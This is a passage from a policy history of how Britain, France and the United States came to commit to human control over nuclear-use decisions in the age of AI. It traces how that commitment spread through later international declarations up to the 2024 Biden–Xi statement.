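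The guidelines committed a nuclear state to hear its allies if there was time, but the special weight given to allied views did not let them compel or veto a launch. According to Gower, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, can ask any of the three nuclear members to launch, but that country's leader decides. Once a Prime Minister had agreed to release British tactical weapons, however, NATO commanders could receive some authority over how to use them.

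Bilateral deals gave Britain stronger rights over some American weapons. The 1943 Quebec Agreement required British approval for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. During the Cold War, the Prime Minister had a role in authorising American nuclear strikes from British bases. From 1958 to 1963, the Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles under a dual-key system, which required the consent of both countries.

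### France's own controls and American help

France had settled who could order a nuclear strike before it left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. A decree of January 1964 gave the President authority over the strategic air force, then the only French force with nuclear weapons, and another in 1996 formally extended that authority to all French nuclear forces. Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, describes a chain of three people. The President gives the order. According to former presidents and their aides, the President holds one half of the code and his private chief of staff holds the other. The chief of the defence staff then authenticates the order and passes it on.

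French warheads also have their own codes, which the defence minister's staff oversees. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, whom Pelopidas quotes, maintains that no weapon can detonate without its code and that French submarine commanders, unlike American ones, have never been technically able to launch armed missiles alone. Pelopidas urges caution about such accounts. They come mostly from people whose duty is to make the system sound reliable, and a 2008 law lets the government keep nuclear documents secret forever.

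The French arrangement has failed in a way that the British letters are meant to prevent. One of the strategic air force's generals later recalled that when President Georges Pompidou died in office in 1974, the force received a message to ignore any order from the presidency because nobody knew where the code was. The code was in Pompidou's safe, which a locksmith from the intelligence services had to open.

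France called its nuclear force independent, and until 1989 most outsiders believed France had developed it alone. That year "The Covert French Connection," an article in *Foreign Policy* by the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman, reported that the United States had been secretly helping France since 1973. Ullman based it on interviews with more than 100 former officials. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, documents released later confirm the essentials of his account but show that the cooperation began earlier. France asked for help with its missiles in December 1969, and President Richard Nixon agreed in principle after meeting French President Georges Pompidou in February 1970.

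The help was modest at first. Burr (2011) reports in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* that in 1971 Nixon approved advice on nuclear safety, computer exports, and help in making existing missiles more reliable. In 1975 President Gerald Ford added help in protecting missiles against attack and information on multiple warheads. The most sensitive proposal was "negative guidance", in which American experts would not give French scientists a warhead design but would tell them when they were going wrong. Ullman's sources maintained that this happened. The released documents show the French asking for it in 1973 and American officials hesitating in 1975, but they do not show when the guidance began.

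In return for the aid, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mainly wanted influence over "the basic orientation of French policy." He hoped the aid would keep France from uniting Europe against the United States. The documents released so far do not show him asking France to adopt American launch procedures.

Both governments confirmed the cooperation in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the cooperation had improved French missile systems, "including supporting command and control systems". French officials replied, in the same newspaper's *The World* (1989), that it had no effect on "the independence of French decision-making". Both statements could be true, because a state can accept advice on radio links or cables and still decide for itself who gives the order.

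### Ownership of the warhead

Britain is the best test of why allies accepted American controls, because it had American and British warheads at the same time. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered American warheads for British aircraft. Ten months later, his government sold Britain missiles for British warheads without requiring a lock, so the control applied to American warheads rather than to everything Washington supplied. It would be a stretch to call this policy diffusion, since West Germany, for example, accepted bombs that came with locks but never adopted a policy on locks. Washington has no such leverage over AI that an ally builds for its own command posts, so a rule on such AI would have to spread by persuasion.

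Britain may instead have left locks off its submarine missiles because it copied American naval practice. Bellovin notes that the US Navy left PALs off its own submarine missiles because no foreigners had custody of them, an enemy was unlikely to capture them, and radio contact with a submerged boat was difficult. But the US Navy was planning a launch control for its submarines by 1997 and later installed one, while Britain, according to Gower, still had no lock more than twenty years after 1997. The BBC's 2007 investigation also found that the Royal Air Force used a key like that of a bicycle lock to arm its own bombs until it retired them in the 1990s. The naval reasons for leaving off PALs did not apply to those bombs, which were on land.

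France fits the pattern less well because it owned its warheads and still locked them. American advice may have contributed. Bellovin cites several books reporting that the United States offered details of PAL designs to other nuclear powers, including an unsuccessful approach to the Soviet Union in 1971. From 1971, American aid to France included nuclear safety, and in 1985 the two governments widened their agreement to cover the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear installations.

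The dates only partly support an American origin. The decree that reserved the decision to the President came six years before Nixon changed policy, when Washington was still refusing to help. If Tertrais is right about the submarines, French boats also had a technical bar on unauthorised launch well before the US Navy's did, so France cannot have copied it from them. American engineers could still have influenced the design of the French locks. No public document settles this, and the French files that might remain closed.

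## From American rules on autonomy to a joint commitment, 2012–2022

On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive that, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. This gave the United States a long head start if rules on AI have to spread by persuasion. The three allied nuclear states promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions almost ten years later, but the directive contributed much less to that promise than its early date suggests.

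### American advice and the 2012 directive

The central rule of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of judgment open, and "judgment" is a looser term than "control". American officials have defended both choices. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), they have largely avoided the word "control" in talks on autonomous weapons and speak instead of machines that carry out the commander's intent. Supporters of the judgment standard also find "human in the loop" misleading, because it suggests that someone steers a weapon from launch to impact. The department kept the standard when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

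The allies' nuclear commitments of 2022 refer to "human control" and to a human "in the loop", but neither phrase came from the directive.

A more direct American source appeared early in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm" its existing policy that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an administration sets out its nuclear policy, and wanted Washington to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, a column on the security website The Cipher Brief, adds that the United States should also press the other nuclear states, including Britain and France. On that reading, the two allies had no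 special part in writing the rule and had to be persuaded, much like India or Pakistan.

The commission asked the US government to publish a policy it already had. Its advice covered only the authorisation of nuclear use, so a government could have followed it fully while leaving all warning and planning to machines.

### Britain adds one word

Britain had published a similar sentence in March 2021 that did not mention AI. The government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* stated that only the Prime Minister could authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that this "ensures that political control is maintained at all times". The phrase reflects an old concern about who commands the armed forces.

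The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, promised that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", Britain would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". This wording applied a phrase from 2021 to AI and added "human" before "political control". The strategy also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

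The promise leaves Britain free to use AI in its nuclear forces. The same section of the strategy warns that AI could encourage "machine-speed escalation", but adds that it could also make strategic relations more stable through better modelling and better-informed decisions. Many uses are permitted because the ministry defines AI very broadly. European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) quotes the ministry's definition of AI as a family of technologies that may let machines do tasks "normally requiring human or biological intelligence".

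### What France had said by then

France had published general rules on military AI before August 2022, but apparently nothing about AI in nuclear command. Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, surveyed French strategies, speeches, a task-force report and a doctrine paper, and found no official document that dealt directly with the subject or even discussed the broader relationship between AI and nuclear strategy. The general rules were still relevant, because France refused to leave life-or-death decisions to a machine acting beyond any human control, and its armed forces were to maintain "sufficient human control" and the permanent responsibility of commanders.

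Fayet, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, gives several reasons for France's silence. Few people in France work on these questions, and many considered the technology too immature to discuss. Most officials in the field treated AI as a "non-subject", partly because talking about it seemed to diminish the purity of nuclear deterrence. The armed forces' doctrine writers also had no standing to raise it, since nuclear strategy belongs to the President and his private chief of staff. She sums up the French attitude as saying nothing either because AI in nuclear command is too dangerous to talk about or because nuclear command is so sensitive that France will never put AI in it.

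Her survey came out in November 2023, more than a year after France signed the joint commitment. The joint commitment doesn't mention AI either, which makes her finding less surprising.

### The joint paper and the American review

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper dated 29 July. They wrote it for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference, which opened in New York on 1 August 2022. The seventh of nine points on reducing risk in paragraph 5 commits the three governments to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They describe this as "consistent with long-standing policy".

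The neighbouring points in the paper concern secure storage, time for leaders to deliberate, and communication links between capitals. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and the three governments also used the paper to condemn its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". They aimed at least partly to show the treaty's other members what responsible nuclear states do, and a promise about human control served that purpose even if no one was thinking about machine learning. Because the text names no technology, it also applies to the rule-based automation that nuclear forces have used for decades, and France could sign it without ending its silence on AI.

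The American version followed in the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The unclassified review was published on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The promise to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch. Before making it, the department explains that American missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so, and that the President would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

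| | United Kingdom, June 2022 | Joint working paper, July 2022 | United States, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people keep | "human political control" | "human control and involvement" | a human "in the loop" |
| What it applies to | "our nuclear weapons" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision | "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision |
| Whose decision | Not stated | "sovereign decisions" | "decisions by the President" |
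| Which decisions | Not stated | Those "concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Those to "initiate and terminate" employment |
| When | "at all times" | "consistent with long-standing policy" | "in all cases" |
| Mention of AI | Yes | None in the whole paper | None in the sentence or its paragraph |

### Reading the three formulas

The word "informing" widens the promise most. A leader's decision rests on warning data, intelligence and prepared plans, and the joint and American formulas cover all of these where they are critical. The British formula covers none of them, since a Prime Minister has political control of the weapons even if all the information he or she receives is wrong. "Executing" extends the promise to the people and equipment that authenticate an order, pass it on and carry it out.

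The scope of the promise depends on the word "critical", which no government has defined. SIPRI found that neither the nuclear-armed states nor other states had fully worked out which actions must stay in human hands. Each of the three governments can therefore decide for itself, in secret, that a given piece of software is not critical. This is the weakest point in the text, because a government could automate a step without breaking its promise by reclassifying the step.

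The three governments probably chose "sovereign" because their joint text needed a word that covers a Prime Minister as well as a President, whereas the American review can simply refer to the President. The word also makes clear that they have made the same promise without agreeing to decide together, which matters to France and to a British government that calls its weapons "operationally independent". None of the three has publicly explained the choice. The word describes only the decision, so a decision based on a warning filtered by American software would still be sovereign.

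The phrases for the human role are harder to compare. "In the loop" has a fairly clear meaning for a weapon, but a less clear one for a system that only informs, such as a satellite's software. There it may mean that someone approves each report before it goes further, or merely that someone reads it. "Control and involvement" is also ambiguous. Involvement is the weaker word, and one could read the phrase as promising control over execution and involvement in informing decisions, but the text applies both words to both stages. After confidential discussions among experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, concluded that all five accepted the idea of humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it.

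"Political control" is the only phrase that specifies which human matters. A submarine officer's launch without orders would have a human in the loop but would break the British promise. The letters of last resort fit this formula only if political control "at all times" includes a letter that a Prime Minister wrote months earlier and that a commander opens after that Prime Minister's death, which is presumably the ministry's view.

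Only the American review names the decision to "terminate" nuclear use. That wording would cover a war-planning system that kept proposing or assigning strikes after the first exchange. The joint commitment refers to decisions "concerning" employment, which is broad enough to include ending nuclear use but does not state it explicitly.

### Three uses of AI

The differences are easier to see with particular systems in mind.

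Some software could filter warning data and show operators only the tracks it classifies as real. Britain could install it without breaking its national promise, even if nobody ever saw the rejected tracks. The joint and American formulas would require human involvement only if filtering counts as "critical". In that case, a person should at least be able to inspect and restore rejected tracks. A strict reading of "in the loop" would also require someone to approve every rejection, which would defeat the purpose of the filter. Governments that want such software will almost certainly choose the looser reading, which the texts permit.

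Software that ranks strike options more clearly informs a decision, and it would be hard to argue that the ranking isn't critical. In the current American process, as SIPRI describes it, Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, so planners could check a machine's list and change it. All three formulas permit the ranking if planners keep that role. If the system instead sent its list straight to the President, an American lawyer could argue that the President is the human in the loop, and nothing in the wording excludes that reading. A critic could answer that a person with six minutes and one list has little control over how the list was made. The British formula would allow the equivalent arrangement as long as the Prime Minister chose. The joint text is slightly more demanding, because a government would have to show control of the ranking as well as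 of the choice.

None of the three governments could let a machine originate a launch order, for example after losing contact with the capital, without breaking its promise. Once a leader has given the order, all three formulas would allow software to choose the radio link or encrypt the message, provided people still controlled the critical steps. The formulas differ on whether software could also replace the crew, so that the missile fires as soon as a computer has authenticated the message. That would breach the joint and American promises on any natural reading of "executing", but it might not breach the British one, since the Prime Minister would have given the order. The joint text therefore gave Britain, whose submarines reportedly rely on the crew instead of a coded lock, a protection that its national promise of June 2022 lacks.

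### Who influenced whom

Britain published in June, the three governments published jointly at the end of July, and the United States published on its own in October. These dates count against the idea that Washington led and the others followed.

The publication dates may not show which text came first. The Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version of its Nuclear Posture Review in March 2022, and by 5 August journalists were describing parts of it, as Hadley (2022) did in *'Sole Purpose' Policy Didn't Make It Into Nuclear Posture Review*. The sentence on the human in the loop could have been in the March version, before Britain published anything on AI and nuclear weapons. It could also be a late addition that the Pentagon copied from the joint paper, and only someone with access to the classified text could tell which.

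The British promise still appears to have originated in Britain. Its distinctive phrase comes from a British document of 2021, and it has no recognisable wording from the American directive or from NSCAI. A joint paper dated 29 July was very probably in draft by mid-June, so some British officials must have known its language when the ministry published its strategy, but the ministry used its own phrase. British officials may well have taken the general idea from NSCAI's report, more than a year after it appeared, but there is no published evidence that they did.

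An American origin is much more plausible for the sentence in the joint paper. It shares eight consecutive words with the American review, "for all actions critical to informing and executing", which is too odd a phrase for two sets of drafters to choose independently. The word "employment" is weaker evidence. American officials habitually use it for the use of nuclear weapons, while British texts mostly say "use", but it could also reflect the French *emploi*. Another point in the same list, on giving leaders enough time in a crisis, shares the phrase "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" with the review.

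Yet other parts of the paper are British. Its point about dialogue between states with and without nuclear weapons repeats the 2021 Integrated Review almost word for word, including the aim "to increase understanding and reduce the risk of misinterpretation and miscalculation". The human-control sentence may combine wording from more than one country. Britain and France had used the word "control" in public, while American officials tended to avoid it, and the Pentagon went back to "in the loop" when it published alone in October. This evidence is only suggestive, because diplomats had been discussing "human control" of weapons at the United Nations for years and anyone could have proposed the phrase. French contributions are the hardest to detect because the paper was originally written in English.

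Joint drafting tends to produce a text with American and British phrases in neighbouring points. The three governments also presented the text as joint work. In the UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France on the importance* (2022) of the treaty, issued on 1 August, they refer to "the working paper we submitted" and describe it as an illustration of how all three would carry out a pledge that the five NPT nuclear powers had made in January.

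The three governments had plenty of opportunity to settle the substance privately beforehand. The Integrated Review describes Britain's nuclear cooperation with France as "daily and unprecedented" and promises close work with the United States on nuclear deterrence policy. France stays out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs nuclear dialogues for American, British and French experts. Most of these experts are former senior officials, and serving officials of all three governments have routinely joined them. Allies could also have influenced Washington, since the American review lists their perspectives among the things that inform US declaratory policy. None of these sources records a discussion of AI or of the sentence in question, so they show only that an earlier understanding was possible.

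There is almost no evidence that these commitments required governments to change what they were doing. NSCAI wanted the United States to affirm "existing" policy, Britain promised to ensure that control "is maintained", and the joint paper refers to "long-standing policy". No government announced that it had removed a system, cancelled a project or changed a procedure. France's public position changed the most, from no statement on the subject to signing the joint paper, but the commitment was compatible with everything it had already said about machines and lethal force.

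Coercion is the least likely explanation. Britain, the more dependent ally, published before France, but it did so before the United States had a public rule to impose, and in different words. More likely, three governments that already agreed wrote down their agreement together, and American drafters probably supplied the most important phrase. That phrase included "informing," which was in neither the British strategy nor NSCAI's recommendation, so the joint paper committed Britain and France to more than either had published alone.

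### Whether a human in the loop is enough

The main criticism of all three formulas is that a person can fully control a decision and still make it on false information. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that ruling out autonomous launch does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launch. Opaque models that make confident errors remain dangerous with a human in the loop, and attackers can tamper with them. Operators prone to automation bias may miss a model's errors, while others may distrust it so much that they hesitate when it is right. Evidence that the UK Parliament published for a House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems makes the similar point that, even with human control, leaders need accurate information and as much time as possible.

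Saltini and Pan would replace the promise with a numerical limit on risk. Their model is the American regulation of nuclear power stations. In 1986, regulators decided that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, and they later gave operators more freedom in how to meet such goals. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest, as an example, keeping the risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one failure and follows each safeguard that might stop it.

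To illustrate with invented figures, suppose warning software falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Other sensors fail to correct the report one time in a hundred, operators then fail to catch it one time in a hundred, and a leader who receives it orders a strike one time in a hundred. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million, which would use up the whole allowance. If the operators come to trust the software and miss one false report in ten, the risk rises to 1 in a million. If the leader also relies on a summary from the same model and becomes ten times more likely to accept the error, the risk rises to 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the original figure, with the same number of humans in the loop.

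This is a strong argument against treating the commitment as sufficient, but it slightly understates what the joint text requires. The text goes beyond promising that humans will decide and also requires human control over critical information. However, it requires only that people be present and in control, and sets no standard for how often they must catch an error.

Under the proposed replacement, engineers would have to guess at many of the probabilities because they have no data from real nuclear attacks. They know least about how people behave under that kind of stress, which is the most important factor. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.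 They also object that such promises are hard to verify, which is true, but a rival could hardly verify a claim of 1 in 10 million either, at least without seeing a state's most secret systems.

A vague promise has the advantage that governments will sign it. France would not discuss AI in nuclear command, yet it accepted a sentence that named no technology, gave no figures and left "critical" undefined. SIPRI considers the principle of human control an implicit norm among the five NPT nuclear states. It recommends that they confirm the principle explicitly and also pursue a concrete, easily achievable goal, such as a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The Arms Control Association calls such commitments "meaningful first steps". Saltini and Pan themselves want Washington and Beijing to build on their promise of human control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an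 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts meaningful human control first among five principles for using AI in nuclear forces.

Governments have been slow to go further. Two and a half years after the joint paper, SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found that AI had advanced quickly while the rules for its use in nuclear weapons still centred on keeping a human in the loop. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*, when a member of Parliament later asked about AI in British nuclear operations, the defence minister Luke Pollard promised "human political control" whatever AI Britain might use in its strategic systems. His answer repeated the June 2022 formula but narrowed the joint paper's commitment by omitting its words about informing a decision.

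## Taking the commitment to other states, 2023–2024

On 16 February 2023, less than seven months after the three allies submitted their joint paper, the US State Department asked every other government to accept the paper's sentence on nuclear weapons. The request was part of the new Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The department announced the declaration in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised.

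### The American declaration

The Declaration is a non-binding list of practices that states should follow when they develop or use military AI. It covers testing, review by senior officials, unintended bias and the ability to switch a system off. The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* identifies the Declaration's author as Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the university who was then a senior Pentagon official. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, describes the Declaration as an international version of the Pentagon's and NATO's principles. Three governments produced the joint paper of 2022, but the Declaration began as an American text, so later changes to it are evidence of what other governments wanted.

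The Declaration was also part of a separate dispute over whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which many states and campaigners wanted. The US State Department (2023), in written answers to the news site Breaking Defense, argued that it was too early to negotiate one and presented the Declaration as a foundation for talks on responsible use. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". A government could therefore refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

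The Declaration's nuclear clause began "States should maintain human control and involvement" and continued exactly as in the joint paper, according to the full quotation in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The three governments had written "we will maintain" in 2022, so the Declaration turned a promise about their own conduct into advice to all states. Less than four months before the Declaration, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop". The Declaration instead used the allied wording, which included "control", a word American officials usually avoided in talks on autonomous weapons. Washington apparently preferred to offer other states a sentence that two allies had already accepted.

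DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described the clause as keeping AI from "any involvement in nuclear weapons employment". That description is much stricter than the text, which requires humans to stay in control but allows software to assist them in many ways.

### How the nuclear clause disappeared

In September 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, was still promoting the clause at the UN General Assembly. According to VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, she wanted countries to adopt it "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because more adopters would make it more of a real norm. At the end of October, the American Journal of International Law still reported no endorsing states.

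Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration (Steene and Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). By the formal launch on 13 November, the United States had 45 partners, and the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists Britain and France among them. The text they endorsed had ten measures instead of twelve and did not mention nuclear weapons.

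Most of the other changes were small. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) compared the two versions and found that governments had mainly negotiated over single words. On bias, for example, "deliberate steps" in the February version became "proactive steps" in November. The first phrase comes from the Pentagon's 2020 principles and the second from NATO's 2021 principles, so on this point allied wording replaced American wording. The November text also requires that defence staff can see how developers built a system, as well as audit it, and adds that training should reduce the risk of automation bias.

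The November text still matters for NC3, even though it dropped the Declaration's promise about nuclear decisions. Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks explain that its term "military AI capabilities" includes decision support and the fusion of intelligence and surveillance data. None of the ten measures exempts missile warning. The Declaration calls for senior officials to oversee any AI with "high-consequence applications", and for more rigorous testing where a failure could do more harm. It also gained a measure against the error that a human in the loop is most likely to make. However, each state judges for itself what testing is "appropriate", and can do so in secret.

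Jenkins gave the only official explanation on record for the removal. According to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), she said at the launch that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". She did not say which allies had doubts or what the doubts were.

Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, offers a more specific reason. He writes that many signatories were reluctant to agree to constrain nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. He names no state and cites no official, and his comparison contains at least one mistake, since he says the November text dropped a pledge to continue discussions when the pledge is still there. But the list of endorsers supports his explanation. Austria, Ireland and Malta all belong to the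 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and a government that considers the weapons illegitimate has an obvious reason not to sign a rule for using them properly.

But those three countries are not treaty allies of the United States. If Jenkins meant "allies" literally, the doubts came from somewhere else. Britain and France are unlikely to have objected to the wording, which they had signed in 2022 and would endorse again in 2024. They might have objected to including it in a general text on military AI, particularly France, where most officials treated AI in nuclear command as a "non-subject", but no published evidence supports this. American officials could also have decided to save the clause for talks among the nuclear powers, though Jenkins's remarks in September make it hard to believe that this was the plan all along. If Jenkins used "allies" loosely to mean friendly governments,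 Depp's explanation is the most likely of these.

The United States gave way, regardless of who objected. The removal of the clause is the clearest reversal of a stated position in these two years, and it suggests that other governments also influenced the strongest ally.

The endorsing states did not return to the subject when they began implementing the Declaration. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes a two-day meeting near Washington in March 2024, with 46 endorsing governments and 14 observers. They set up three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight, to put the ten measures into practice. No group's reported remit included nuclear weapons, and neither Britain nor France led a group.

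### The appeal to China and Russia

American officials argued for the clause in speeches after it was dropped from the Declaration. In January 2024, Horowitz said he hoped other countries would make "explicit" a commitment to human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to The Watch's *Nations working to create rules for use of AI, autonomous weapons*.

On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told an online briefing that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and would welcome "a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Rai (2024), in *AI must not be allowed to control nuclear weapons*, adds that Dean thought such a statement would be especially welcome from the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises.

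Rai paraphrased the briefing as saying that Britain and France had "followed suit" after the American commitment. But in 2022 the British promise was published first and the American review last.

State Department officials wanted a joint statement to provide assurance and to bring in more countries. Alexandra Bell, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs, said in July 2024 that such statements can "provide assurances regarding how States adopt these technologies". In her *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, she described the 2022 commitment as a "clear red line with respect to the use of AI and automation". The joint paper never mentions AI, so this was an official American reading of the commitment. Jenkins had also hoped for a norm that would cover all countries.

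Bell praised the three allies' conduct as a "striking contrast to the other Nuclear Weapons States", meaning China and Russia, and in the same speech encouraged both to adopt the allies' commitment. The joint paper also condemned Russian nuclear rhetoric. China and Russia had little reason to accept a commitment that the United States was using to criticise them.

In 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, proposed that all P5 states keep a human in the loop for nuclear command and control, set up crisis communication channels, give notice of missile launches and be more open about nuclear policy. Bell reported that the P5 talks had produced no consensus on any of these proposals. China had its own priorities, and in February 2024 it called on the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty on no first use.

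### The clause returns in Seoul

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 and produced a non-binding text, the Blueprint for Action. It describes human control and involvement in nuclear decisions as "especially crucial" and repeats the joint paper's words about informing and executing those decisions. A report on Swissinfo lists the clause among the details added since the previous year's text. The Blueprint, which was not a US document, thus restored wording that had been removed from an American declaration ten months earlier.

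Su and colleagues note that the Blueprint repeats the 2022 language, but no published account names the government that proposed it. The United States is a plausible candidate because it had been trying to spread the language for more than a year and a half. Britain is another, because it had urged other nuclear states to make similar promises since June 2022 and, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*, co-hosted the summit. South Korean or Dutch officials could also have copied the language from the February 2023 Declaration.

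According to a summary by Vision IAS (2024), an Indian exam-coaching company, the clause now included a reservation that human control is "without prejudice to" the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This addresses the worry Depp described, since a state that opposes nuclear weapons can endorse the clause and still maintain that nobody should have them. The addition is indirect evidence that he was right about why the clause disappeared in 2023.

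Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* puts the number of nations that sent government representatives at 96. Just over 60 of them endorsed the Blueprint, including the American allies Britain, France, Australia and Japan. China and roughly 30 other countries attended but did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine (GZERO Media, *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 2024).

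China had joined 56 other governments in endorsing the first summit's call to action in 2023, which had no nuclear clause. The clause may be why China did not endorse the Blueprint, since the White House had already disclosed that Beijing would not commit itself to human control of nuclear decisions. But the Blueprint was also longer and more practical than the 2023 text, so China may have disliked something else in it. Xi Jinping's acceptance of a version of the principle two months later also suggests that the clause may not have been the reason.

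### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed a need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the Arms Control Association reports. The Chinese foreign ministry published almost the same words in English, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", so what they agreed is not in dispute.

| Text | Form of the commitment | What humans must control | Who accepted it |
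|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, July 2022 | "we will maintain" | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| US Declaration, February 2023 | "States should maintain" | The same | The United States alone, in public |
| US Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Not stated | 58 states by November 2024 |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | "especially crucial to maintain" | The same as in 2022 | More than 60 states |
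| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the need to maintain" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | China and the United States |

The Lima statement rules out little more than a machine that decides on nuclear use by itself. It omits everything that happens before and after that decision, so it would permit software that filters all the warning data, ranks strike options for the leader, or fires the missile after authenticating an order.

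The Lima statement is close to the 2021 advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also concerned only the authorisation of nuclear use. The statement is more directly linked to AI than the joint paper, because the two leaders discussed the risks of military AI in the same passage.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls the statement "an encouraging precedent" but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. It argues that leaders must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. All three concern the informing stage, which the joint paper covers but the Lima statement does not.

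No public document explains why the wording was so narrow. China may have wanted to keep its options open on AI for warning and planning, or it may have refused to repeat a sentence from an allied paper it had not helped write. Summit statements also tend to be short. American officials may not have asked for more, since they often described the goal narrowly themselves. In the summer of 2024, the White House official Tarun Chhabra said that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". Two leaders could meet that goal without mentioning early warning.

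There is also no published sign that Britain or France helped produce the Lima statement, which Su and colleagues describe as the product of a bilateral meeting. The P5 process would have been the natural route for British and French influence, but the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) reports that the official five-power dialogue did not cover AI in nuclear systems. Experts from all five countries did discuss the subject unofficially in the Normandy P5 Initiative, which met from January 2022 to December 2024 with occasional support from the Normandy region of France and gradually concentrated on AI in NC3. British and French participants could have made the idea more familiar in Beijing that way, though nothing connects the initiative to the Lima text. The United States may also have told its allies what it was going to propose,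 but that would be consultation rather than a share in producing the statement.

### How much the three signatures counted

The number of endorsements in Seoul overstates how many states the allies persuaded. Most of the endorsers have no nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by agreeing. Four do have them, but three of those wrote the sentence, so Pakistan was the only new nuclear-armed supporter.

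Pakistan is the best example of a state that the allies may have persuaded. In March 2024 Depp counted it, with India and Israel, among the nuclear-armed states that had said nothing about human control. It endorsed the Blueprint six months later. In a later submission to the United Nations, it noted that "some states have publicly committed" to human control over nuclear use, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Pakistan was therefore at least aware of other states' commitments when it made its own. But it had proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in March 2023, so it probably favoured human control of weapons anyway, and the allies may have influenced only its wording.

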